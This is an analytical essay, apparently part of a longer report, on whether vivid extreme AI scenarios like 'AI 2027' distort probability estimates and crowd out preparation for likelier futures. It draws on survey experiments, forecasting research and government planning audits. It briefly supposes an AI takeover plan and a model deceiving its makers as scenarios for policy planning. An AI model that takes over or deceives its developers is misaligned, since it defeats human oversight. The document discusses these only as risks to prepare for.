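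Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported clearer evidence of exaggeration. Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for several possible futures and give each a probability. The futures covered every possibility without overlapping, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but after the exercise they added up to more. For example, giving each of four such futures a 40% chance makes a total of 160%. The experts may have neglected some futures before the exercise, but correcting that would not justify a total above 100%. The effect was strongest among the flexible thinkers, who were otherwise Tetlock's better forecasters.

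Scenarios also make it easy to overestimate a plan's chance of success. Suppose an AI needs seven steps to take over, and each has a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones did. The plan then has a 0.9⁷, or about 48%, chance of working, so it is slightly more likely to fail. But it could fail at any of the seven steps, and the chance of it failing at any particular one is at most 10%. A scenario in which the plan fails therefore has to depict one of seven unlikely failures, even though failure is the more likely outcome overall. Tversky and Kahneman warn about this bias too, although they think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

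### Experiments with texts and talks about AI

The best figures on how a warning about AI changes probability estimates come from a talk rather than a written scenario. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

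Before and after the event, 89 people gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, so the median's rise from 50% to 70% was a move of only one range. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
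|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers moved further. They also became more confident in their answers. The decline among experts comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares had no control group, and their audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Some may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to the speaker for an hour.

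Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether texts that describe AI in human terms change readers' opinions, and found little or no immediate effect. They also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the first opinion had shifted than if it had not, and 37 times more likely for the second.

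The evidence on humans losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though that question was the closest to what the packet described. The readers' views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. A warning can therefore make people dislike AI more without clearly convincing them of the particular danger. (According to the University of Zurich, such warnings also don't automatically distract people from present harms.)

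The result for safety testing is weaker than it appears. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so part of the change could come from the questions. The result for AI's effect on society is more dependable because they asked the same question both times. But they didn't ask anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

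Experts' views seem harder to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts to read. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid scenario set in the near future. Another was a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the vivid scenario had about the same effect as the news article.

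Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. A comparison of two groups that small would usually miss anything but a large effect. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that one vivid text greatly changes experts' opinions, but it doesn't rule out a modest change.

The date in a scenario may matter less than critics fear, at least when the subject is jobs. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which randomly chosen groups read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the latest. But the passages were short and had no characters or plot.

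A scenario can also change people's estimates of events that it doesn't depict. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot experiment with 42 participants. About half first imagined being the American president in a scenario where China was about to hand its military to a rapidly improving AI and advisers recommended an immediate strike. They gave higher probabilities to later cooperation between the two countries than the other group did. For example, their average estimate that the countries would allow mutual inspections of AI laboratories was 28%, compared with 23% in the other group. If the result holds up in a larger sample, a disaster story may lead some readers to expect governments to prevent the disaster.

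There is little evidence that films have stronger effects than written scenarios. According to the political science site Good Authority, films about killer robots probably do little to change Americans' views on autonomous weapons. The site suggests that only deep immersion in science fiction changes those views, and that most opposition comes from worries about the weapons themselves.

Nobody appears to have run the most direct experiment: giving *AI 2027* to a random half of a large group, then asking everyone for the probability of a fast takeoff.

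### Exaggeration or a correction?

Psychologists have also found the opposite bias. When people learn about a rare event from experience, they usually act as if it were rarer than it is. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, had 250 students choose repeatedly between doors on a screen that gave or took points worth money. In one choice, one door always took 4 points. The other usually took nothing but took 40 points one time in ten, so the average loss was the same. After plenty of practice, the students still picked the risky door 79% of the time.

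Participants neglected rare results even more when those results weren't extreme. Another group chose between a certain gain of 36 points and a door that gave 40 points nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. They picked the risky door 91% of the time. That was about 12 percentage points more often than when the rare bad result was also the worst result in the game, a moderate effect of 0.56 standard deviations. In choices where the rare result was the better one, the difference was about 18 percentage points, or 0.82 standard deviations.

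Mason and colleagues reproduced the general pattern with a model in which people recall only three past results. A random set of three results leaves out a one-in-ten event 73% of the time (0.9³). The model fitted better when the researchers made extreme results slightly more likely to come to mind, but people still gave the rare event too little weight overall.

Someone who has used AI every day for three years is in a similar position to these students. They have seen wrong answers and perhaps a lost job, but no catastrophe such as a takeover. A vivid scenario gives them an example they haven't experienced, so it could bring an estimate that was too low closer to the truth.

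The comparison isn't exact, because the students had seen the rare result many times and nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. Most people know about the possibility only from descriptions, and Mason and colleagues note that people usually give rare events too much weight when someone tells them the odds. A scenario that describes an event without giving its odds differs from both kinds of experiment, those where people see the results repeatedly and those where they are told the odds.

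To tell a correction from an exaggeration, researchers need a benchmark, meaning an independent estimate of the true probability. Suppose the right figure for some event is 10%, and two people read the same scenario:

| Reader | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 2% | 7% | 8 points | 3 points |
| Second reader | 30% | 35% | 20 points | 25 points |

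Both estimates rise by 5 points, but only the first reader's becomes more accurate. A study that reports only the average change would not show this difference. Researchers should measure each person's estimate before and after reading, compare the changes with those of people who read something else, and check both estimates against the benchmark.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could use case counts to estimate the real risk of infection. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a study in which Sinclair and colleagues found that people perceived this risk more accurately when they combined facts about it with imagined consequences. AI scenarios often don't include such facts about risk.

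There is no agreed benchmark for the risk of extinction. Kestin and Soares compare their audience with AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median answer to a similar question was 5% and whose mean was 16%. By that standard, the audience was much too worried before the talk and more so afterwards. But the researchers weren't told to assume that companies would go ahead unimpeded, and AI advanced a great deal in the years between the surveys. A rise in the audience's average from 50.5% to 56.9% would make it more accurate only if the right answer is above the midpoint, 53.7%. Christiano's estimates imply a risk of well over 30% if companies develop superintelligence at full speed, which could be on either side of that midpoint.

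Forecasts about the near future are easier to check. Researchers could take twenty predictions about the coming year from a fast scenario, ask readers and non-readers how likely each one is, and score their answers when the year ends. Suppose readers give each prediction a 60% chance and non-readers give each 30%. If ten come true, the readers' average squared error is 0.26 and the non-readers' is 0.29, so the readers did slightly better. If only four come true, the errors are 0.32 and 0.17, and reading the scenario made the readers' forecasts much worse.

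*AI 2027* probably corrected more people than it misled about the speed of AI progress. Benjamin Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated recent progress, so readers who expected faster progress after reading the scenario were likely moving in the right direction. That doesn't justify a higher estimate of the risk of extinction, which can't yet be checked against outcomes.

### How people read *AI 2027*

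Toby Ord wrote for Forethought that many media outlets had reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, although its authors intended it as an important illustrative scenario. The mistake is somewhat understandable, because Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story their "best guess", and their site's description for search results and shared links is "A research-backed AI scenario forecast." They do say in the foreword that the story shows only one of many possible futures, but someone who saw only the link would have read the word "forecast" beside a title with a year in it.

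Ord thinks a single year is a poor way to communicate an uncertain date. He writes that most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, though academics may hope they will read it as a median. His example is Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, with an 80% chance of arrival between 2027 and some time after 2050. If Kokotajlo had said "four years", almost everyone would have understood something like three to five. Ord suggests telling a policymaker that such AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that the date falls outside even that range.

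The title "AI 2027" can also mislead people about when the catastrophe happens. A reader who remembers only that the scenario was about human extinction may assume it happens in 2027, more than two years before the mid-2030 date in the race ending. If they are still alive in January 2028, they may think the scenario was wrong, even though its worst ending would not have killed them by then.

The computer scientist Ben Recht argues that scenarios like *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts", because they repeat what engineers, executives and investors say they want (Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*). He isn't impressed when such predictions come true, because companies are spending trillions of dollars to make that happen. This is a fair reason to give the writers less credit for foresight, but it doesn't make the scenario less useful to readers, since the plans of companies with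 that much money are good evidence of what they will try to do.

### Disclaimers, probabilities and a second story

A label saying a story is hypothetical probably won't prevent the effect. Carroll's students knew they were only imagining a Carter or Ford victory, because the experimenter had told them to, and their expectations still changed. No experiment seems to have tested a disclaimer on an AI scenario. The note about dates in the foreword to *AI 2027* was added seven months after publication, too late for earlier readers who didn't return.

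There is better evidence for getting readers to think in numbers. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. Small changes to the questions prevented most of these errors.

| How students answered | Students | Share who made the error |
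|---|---|---|
| In percentages | 147 | 65% |
| In percentages, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| In numbers of men out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| In numbers out of 100, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 360 | 11% |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further and argued that using frequencies can make many such biases disappear. Collins reviews the resulting dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, where the conjunction fallacy is one of three main examples. In Tversky and Kahneman's own results, frequencies greatly reduced the fallacy but did not eliminate it. Arguments and bets did little to reduce it in their problem about one woman's personality.

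An author could use the same method at the end of a scenario by asking readers to imagine 100 worlds like ours. In how many do companies automate AI research by the end of 2028? In how many of those does superintelligence follow within a year? And in how many of those do AIs take over? A reader who answers 40, then 20, then 6 has estimated a 6% chance for the whole sequence, however convincing it felt. If the author just states a probability, readers may ignore or forget it.

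Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, that frightening AI scenarios can also lead to "probability neglect", in which people react to the possibility of a disaster and pay little attention to how likely it is. A reader might correctly remember that a catastrophe has a 5% chance and still support policies that would make sense only at 50%. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people what they would do as well as how likely they think the catastrophe is.

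Adding a second scenario might help, since people in Carroll's research who imagined the opposite outcome had opposite expectations. But Montgomery and Nelson say that decision-makers often fix on one scenario even when they receive several, and that having several can make it harder to judge which is more likely. Tetlock's experts still made errors when they had a whole set of scenarios. *Imagine Before You Decide* (2025) reports that people are more likely to choose an option after imagining it, but says it is still unclear what happens when they imagine several.

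The choice of second story matters a lot. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* may lower a reader's estimate of extinction, but it can't do much to correct an inflated estimate of a fast takeoff, because it includes a fast takeoff too. A story like Plateau, in which progress stalls, would correct that estimate better. The author could then ask readers to divide 100% among a fast takeoff, slower progress and a stall. Because the answers must total 100%, readers couldn't make the error Tetlock found of raising their estimates for every future at once.

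At the Harvard event, Kestin raised counterarguments for much of the conversation, but newcomers still increased their estimates by an average of 12 points. This is a reason not to expect too much from presenting both sides. Newcomers may have moved further without him, or they may have found Soares's replies convincing. We can't tell which from the survey because no group heard only Soares.

### What happens if the date passes

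Ord expects that some people will dismiss concerns about AI if 2027 passes without the events they associate with it. The damage could reach everyone who works on AI risk, including people who had no part in *AI 2027*. If transformative AI then arrived in 2035, he writes for Forethought, they might have lost much of their influence just when governments needed their advice.

People hold failed warnings against later ones, even when the later ones come from somebody else. In November 2026 Recht compared AI scenarios to *The Population Bomb*, in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. Ehrlich's mistake isn't direct evidence about AI, but half a century later people still cite it against those who extrapolate exponential trends to disaster.

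Most research on false alarms concerns weather. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the rate of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, presumably because fewer people took shelter. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, ran an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms did not significantly change whether participants followed the advice they were given, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast made them follow the advice more and improved their decisions.

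These results support stating probabilities, but people receive many weather warnings and learn how often the warnings are right. A scenario about superintelligence is closer to a single warning, so readers have to judge it mostly by what they think the author claimed. Suppose a reader initially gives a 50% chance that an author is reliable, meaning the author's probabilities are correct, and a 50% chance that the author is an alarmist whose predicted events happen only 2% of the time. The predicted event then doesn't happen.

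| Probability the reader thinks the author gave | Chance that the author is reliable, after the event fails to happen |
|---|---|
| 20% | 45% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

In the first row, for example, no event follows 80% of a reliable author's predictions and 98% of an alarmist's. If the two kinds of author were equally likely to begin with, the probability that this one is reliable after no event is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.98), or 45%. A reader who understood the prediction as a one-in-five chance therefore has little reason to change their mind about the author, while a reader who took it as a near-certainty will mostly stop listening.

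Before the forecasts of November 2026, an uneventful 2027 would have embarrassed mainly people who had misread *AI 2027*. Its authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher that year, so if 2027 ends without one and nobody has deliberately slowed down, even careful readers should trust the authors' dates less, as in the second row.

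## Does attention to extreme futures displace preparation for likely ones?

Someone who knows exactly how improbable a scenario is can still spend too much time on it. Crowding out is the displacement of attention, money or planning from one set of futures by another. Critics of extreme scenarios use the charge to cover three different things:

- People may worry less about fraud or layoffs after reading about extinction.
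- Researchers, officials and legislators may spend their time and budgets on extinction and neglect fraud and layoffs.
- A government may list the skills, equipment and legal powers it wants to have ready, and leave off things that the likelier emergencies would require.

Any of these can happen without the others. A public that worries about everything may have a government that works on only one thing.

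Displacement does harm only if the displaced work was worth more. In the original three-world example, the system for shutting down data centres had an expected value of +4.95. The retraining programme's was slightly higher, at 0.80 × 3 + 0.15 × 20 = 5.40. A government that can do both should do so. If it has staff for only one, it should choose retraining, even though the shutdown system is worth having. But if the chance of catastrophe rises from 5% to 5.5%, and the chance of the ordinary world falls by the same amount, the shutdown system has a slightly higher expected value. Defenders and critics of extreme scenarios therefore both need to compare a precaution's value with that of the work it displaces. It isn't enough to show that the precaution is worthwhile or that it takes staff away from something else.

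### Public concern

The charge that talk of extinction distracts people is several years old. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that position. Lennard (2026) makes a similar charge in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, which The Intercept published in September after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined calls for a slowdown. Lennard calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI, such as those from data centres and military systems. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools had begun banning AI from classrooms.

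This is mainly an argument about who benefits from the warnings. Executives might well prefer questions about superintelligence to questions about water pollution, but that doesn't mean the public forgets about the water. Lennard's own example suggests that it doesn't. Company heads signed a widely reported statement about extinction in 2023, and opposition to data centres grew anyway. (It might have grown faster without the warnings.)

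In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups, not the style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

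As intended, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
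| AI's ability to cause them | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's ability to cause them | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | May 2024 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(A P value is the chance of a change at least this large if the headlines made no difference. The adjustment allows for the large number of hypotheses in the study, 69 in all.)

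If existential warnings distracted people, these ratings should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, though only one rise was clearly more than chance. The seventh, perceived impact in May, fell, with a p-value very close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The June experiment, with 4,800 people, did not repeat that fall, which a critic could otherwise reasonably have cited as evidence of distraction. June's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as May's.

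In the post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, one defender of existential warnings concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments couldn't show what happens to budgets or legislative time. Participants rated each kind of harm separately and could give them all a ten, so they never had to choose among them the way a committee does when it schedules hearings.

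The comparison with the control group measures the effect of reading about extinction instead of reading nothing. In a newspaper, though, a story about extinction may replace one about a biased hiring tool. To test the effect of that replacement, researchers would have to compare the people who read about extinction with those who read about immediate harms, ideally over months and not just minutes after they read five headlines.

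Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the lack of anything in the story that connects to their own lives. They find that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more readily, and they tested such messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, an extinction campaign can waste money that would have done more good elsewhere, even if it doesn't reduce the public's existing worries. One of the paper's four authors works at the Centre for Future Generations, which published the Take-off scenario, so this criticism doesn't come only from people who dismiss extreme futures.

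### Research and policy effort

Preparing for one emergency most visibly displaces preparation for others when a small office faces a deadline. Britain's National Audit Office reported in *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* that the government's emergency-planning unit assigned 56 of its 94 staff to prepare for possible disruption from leaving the European Union without a deal, leaving 38 for every other emergency. Shortly before COVID-19 arrived, the government also paused or postponed some of its work on pandemic flu, including an exercise planned for 2019–20, according to The Herald's report on the same audit.

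The case supports the critics' general point, since planning for one disaster took staff from planning for another. But here an urgent political problem with a fixed date displaced preparation for a rare catastrophe, whereas the usual complaint about AI is that speculative disasters displace everyday ones. Ordinary urgent business probably displaces preparation for rare disasters at least as often as the reverse, because rare disasters have no deadline.

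It's also hard to say how much harm the pause did. The auditors found that the work on leaving the European Union made some departments better able to handle crises. The flu plans also had a serious gap, because they didn't cover a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

For AI policy, the evidence is thinner and mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 followed months of publicity for extinction warnings, but it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The AI Safety Summit that Britain held a few days later focused much more on extreme risks, the subject of three of its four roundtables on risk. Its organizers argued that other international bodies already dealt with bias and misinformation. Nobody knows what either government would have done without the warnings, so we can't tell from these examples how much attention the warnings displaced from other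 risks. The examples do show that governments can still address other problems when extinction warnings are prominent.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and people to stay in control of it. If so, job losses, inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than a takeover by misaligned AI. They call a takeover a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero.

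"AI as Normal Technology" objects to planning around superintelligence mainly because the precautions may make other dangers worse. Its most developed example is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences to build it or banning the release of models that anyone can download. With only a few developers, a government could watch each of them closely. But if AI turns out to be a normal technology, the same policy reduces competition and concentrates power. It also leaves thousands of products relying on a few models, so a flaw in one model exposes every product that uses it. If preparations for the two futures only competed for money, a larger budget would let the government fund both, but it can't resolve this conflict because the two futures call for opposite policies.

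Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. They describe three of their four groups of measures as "no regret" policies, which help whatever happens. These include protecting democratic institutions, building technical expertise in government, and setting up early-warning systems and protections for whistleblowers. The fourth group, which includes open model releases and wider access to AI for defenders, would help in the future they expect but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend it, cautiously, and say governments should be ready to change course.

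That fourth group shows that preparing only for gradual change can make a fast takeoff more dangerous, just as preparing only for takeoff can do harm in a slower world. The case for accepting the first danger weakens as superintelligence becomes more likely, and it was weaker after the forecasts of November 2026 than in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor still make the other half of their argument. In May 2026 they warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restricting companies to stop a small number of criminals can deprive the public of useful tools.

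They also claim that nonproliferation draws attention away from defences closer to the harm. For example, a government worried about AI-designed diseases can control dangerous materials and laboratory equipment, which works whether or not the attacker used AI. They support the claim about attention with reasoning, not with figures on spending or staff.

### Twelve attacks out of fifteen

In the mid-2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security based a national preparedness plan on a deliberately extreme set of 15 National Planning Scenarios, and auditors reviewed the results. Twelve of the scenarios were terrorist attacks, including a nuclear explosion, a nerve gas attack and deliberate food contamination. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and a flu pandemic.

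The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains the choice of scenarios in *Homeland Security* (2005). Officials picked them by their consequences because they thought the probability of a terrorist attack was too uncertain to use. They left out events for which responders already had well-tested plans, and events that called for only part of the response another scenario required. These criteria excluded floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. Some state and local officials objected that the scenarios didn't reflect actual risk. The Department of Homeland Security replied that the scenarios were never meant as predictions and only had to cover the full range of what responders might need to do.

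Most defenders of extreme AI scenarios could give the same reply, so it matters whether it was right. The department listed over 1,600 tasks that the scenarios would involve, identified about 300 as critical, and grouped those into 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue or emergency vaccination. GAO found that 30 of the 36 served every kind of emergency, just as extra hospital beds are needed after both a bombing and an earthquake. Although 80% of the scenarios were about terrorism, only 17% of the resulting capabilities were useful against terrorism alone.

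The six exceptions show the limits of this. Five were for preventing attacks through intelligence work, which does not help with earthquakes. The sixth was the protection of critical infrastructure, which the department linked only to terrorism. GAO pointed out that much of this work would also reduce damage from natural disasters. Shatterproof glass helps in a storm as well as a bombing, and better building codes and zoning can limit flood damage. In this case the skewed scenarios may have done some harm, because an official using the list might have protected a power station against bombers without considering floods.

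Spending was skewed toward terrorism much more than the list of scenarios was. Nearly three-quarters of the department's 2005 grant money for first responders went to programmes focused on terrorism, and many of the responders GAO interviewed wanted equipment they could also use in more common emergencies. But the scenarios can't have caused most of this imbalance, because Congress had directed the money toward terrorism since the attacks of 2001, and the department published the first version of its scenario-based goal only in March 2005. Fear of another attack probably explains both the budget and the choice of scenarios.

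Between 2001 and 2005, terrorism took a larger share of the budget, but the amount for general emergency programmes also grew, only more slowly. Cuts came later, when grants to fire departments fell from $750 million in 2004 to $715 million in 2005, and the administration proposed $500 million for 2006.

GAO worried mainly about how the department would set priorities. Scenarios chosen without regard to probability can show that responders need both radiation detectors and rescue boats, but not how many of each to buy. GAO wanted the department to decide that by considering how likely each emergency was as well as how bad it would be. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans weeks after the audit came out, and Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) predicted years of argument over whether the department's policies had helped or hindered the response. The scenario list included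 a major hurricane, so it can't settle that argument.

### A more varied set of AI crises

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) cites the 12 terrorism scenarios as a warning, and says the imbalance skewed the list of capabilities toward terrorism at the expense of other threats. GAO's count of an early version of the list suggests that it was skewed, but much less than the mix of scenarios would imply.

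They choose their own scenarios for variety instead of likelihood. They start with four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats, and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each kind, they pick three questions, each with two possible answers. For loss of control, they ask whether a few actors or many have the dangerous capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The answers to three such questions can combine in eight ways, and they look for a scenario to fit each combination. When several fit, they prefer the most severe.

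The team then lists 65 capabilities a government might need, each combining an action and a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. A matrix pairs every capability with every scenario. For each pair, raters decide whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score how well the capability would work and how much it would harm others. A government can then search the matrix by whatever rule it prefers, such as looking for capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, or for ones that prepare it for the very worst cases.

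So far the team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the results as illustrations. Getting institutions to act together and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If this result holds up, governments could start on those two without agreeing on how likely any disaster is.

The method still has the problem that Mengesha and colleagues warn about. All four kinds of threat are severe, and the preference for the worse scenario makes the set more so. No group of scenarios covers mass layoffs or everyday fraud. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of threats limits what the method can find, and that if nobody assigns weights to the scenarios, the makeup of the collection determines them.

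Suppose a collection has the American proportions, with 12 scenarios about AI takeovers and 3 about mass layoffs, and a planner counts how many scenarios each capability would help in.

| Capability | Takeovers | Layoffs | Share of all 15 | Share if both kinds count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down data centres | 10 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 42% |
| Emergency income payments | 2 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 33% | 58% |

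Shutting down data centres looks twice as useful as income payments only because the collection has four times as many takeover scenarios as layoff scenarios. The ranking would reverse if each kind had the same total weight, but that weighting is also a judgment about how much each kind matters.

The team also compared its scenarios with five possible worlds for 2030 that the UK Government Office for Science published in June 2026. Every scenario could happen in at least two of those worlds, but as a set they fit Take-off better than Slow Burn, in which most of the crises could not happen. A government that used the resulting list as its whole plan for AI would be poorly prepared for Slow Burn.

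The collection is easier to defend as an addition to existing plans. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or below a minimum likelihood, and its risk register treats AI as a chronic problem, not as a possible cause of a sudden emergency. The extreme AI futures are therefore the ones missing from Britain's official lists. Adding the scenarios could correct that imbalance, though it could create one in a country whose plans already concentrated on AI takeover.

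### The asymmetry of costs

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues consider the defenders' argument that it is worse to prepare too little for the early arrival of transformative AI than too much. If governments prepare too late, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvise rules. Preparing early isn't a waste even if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050, because governments can use their experts, monitoring and ability to test AI systems in the meantime.

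They then give the case against. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't be spent on present problems. Hasty regulation can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, discourage open-source development, and block defensive uses of existing AI. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread over many people and often consist of things that never happen, such as inventions that researchers decided not to pursue, which nobody can count. The argument from asymmetry also has no natural stopping point, because if any reduction in a catastrophic risk justifies its cost, a government can always justify spending more.

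The asymmetry also applies to outcomes short of catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance and retraining take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for mass layoffs before acting will be too late for the first people who lose their jobs. An unprepared government can recover from mass layoffs but not from extinction, and many of those workers might not recover from either. The harm of being late is therefore a reason to prepare for some of the likelier futures too.

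Displacing preparation for likely futures matters less if, as the RAND report maintains, plans for hard cases are often useful in easier ones. The report bases this claim on experience and gives no figures, but GAO's 30 shared capabilities are good evidence for it, as is the British auditors' finding that planning to leave the European Union strengthened some departments. Whether the claim holds for AI depends on which measure is taken.

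The capacity to evaluate AI models is useful in both extreme and likely futures. In a fast takeoff, a government needs its own experts, with access to unreleased models, to test whether the newest one can design a pathogen or is deceiving its makers. In a slower future like Plateau, the same experts could check how easily someone can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model before hackers do it. Particular tests may not last, since leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, but trained staff and a legal right of access last much longer. Sarma and colleagues recommend this capacity under any timeline, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want more technical expertise in government and more research on AI risks. A government could therefore build it without deciding who is right about superintelligence.

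Strict limits on who may build or release powerful models might make a fast takeoff safer by leaving the government with only a few developers to watch, but they would do harm in Plateau, where models improve little. The public would face higher prices and fewer choices, and a small company trying to defend itself against ransomware might lose access to the best tools. Extra staff would not prevent these harms, because they come from the limits themselves. Sarma and colleagues similarly class aggressive near-term safety requirements as sensible only if AI arrives soon.

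The ability to cut off a dangerous system falls somewhere between the two. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the four containment capabilities were the only ones needed in scenarios that threatened human existence but not in lesser global catastrophes. But cutting off systems already in use was decisive, without severe side effects, in 32% of all the scenarios, and the seven existential ones make up only about a quarter. At least a couple of other scenarios must need it too, perhaps some of the cyber ones, whose severity the team hadn't rated.

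Governments can reduce the burden of measures that are useful only in extreme futures by preparing them without putting them into effect. A legislature could draft a licensing law now and set conditions for enacting it. One condition could be AI automating more than half of AI research, which RAND gives as an example of evidence that should make planners revise their assumptions. Drafting the law would take a few people a few months, and it would never affect small companies if AI progressed more slowly. The weakness of this approach is that someone still has to act when the conditions are met. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has already reached several milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, such as passing professional examinations, and that policy did not change dramatically in response to any of them.

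## What happened when climate research leaned on an extreme scenario?

For about fifteen years, much research on the effects of climate change relied on RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions. The scientists who created it meant it as a severe case, but many who used it described it as the expected future. In April 2026, the group that designs emissions scenarios for climate models called RCP8.5's successor implausible and left it out of the new set. Critics of extreme AI scenarios can cite this history as a warning, while defenders can cite what scientists learned from RCP8.5 and other climate researchers' complaint that the worst outcomes got too little attention.

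### What RCP8.5 assumed

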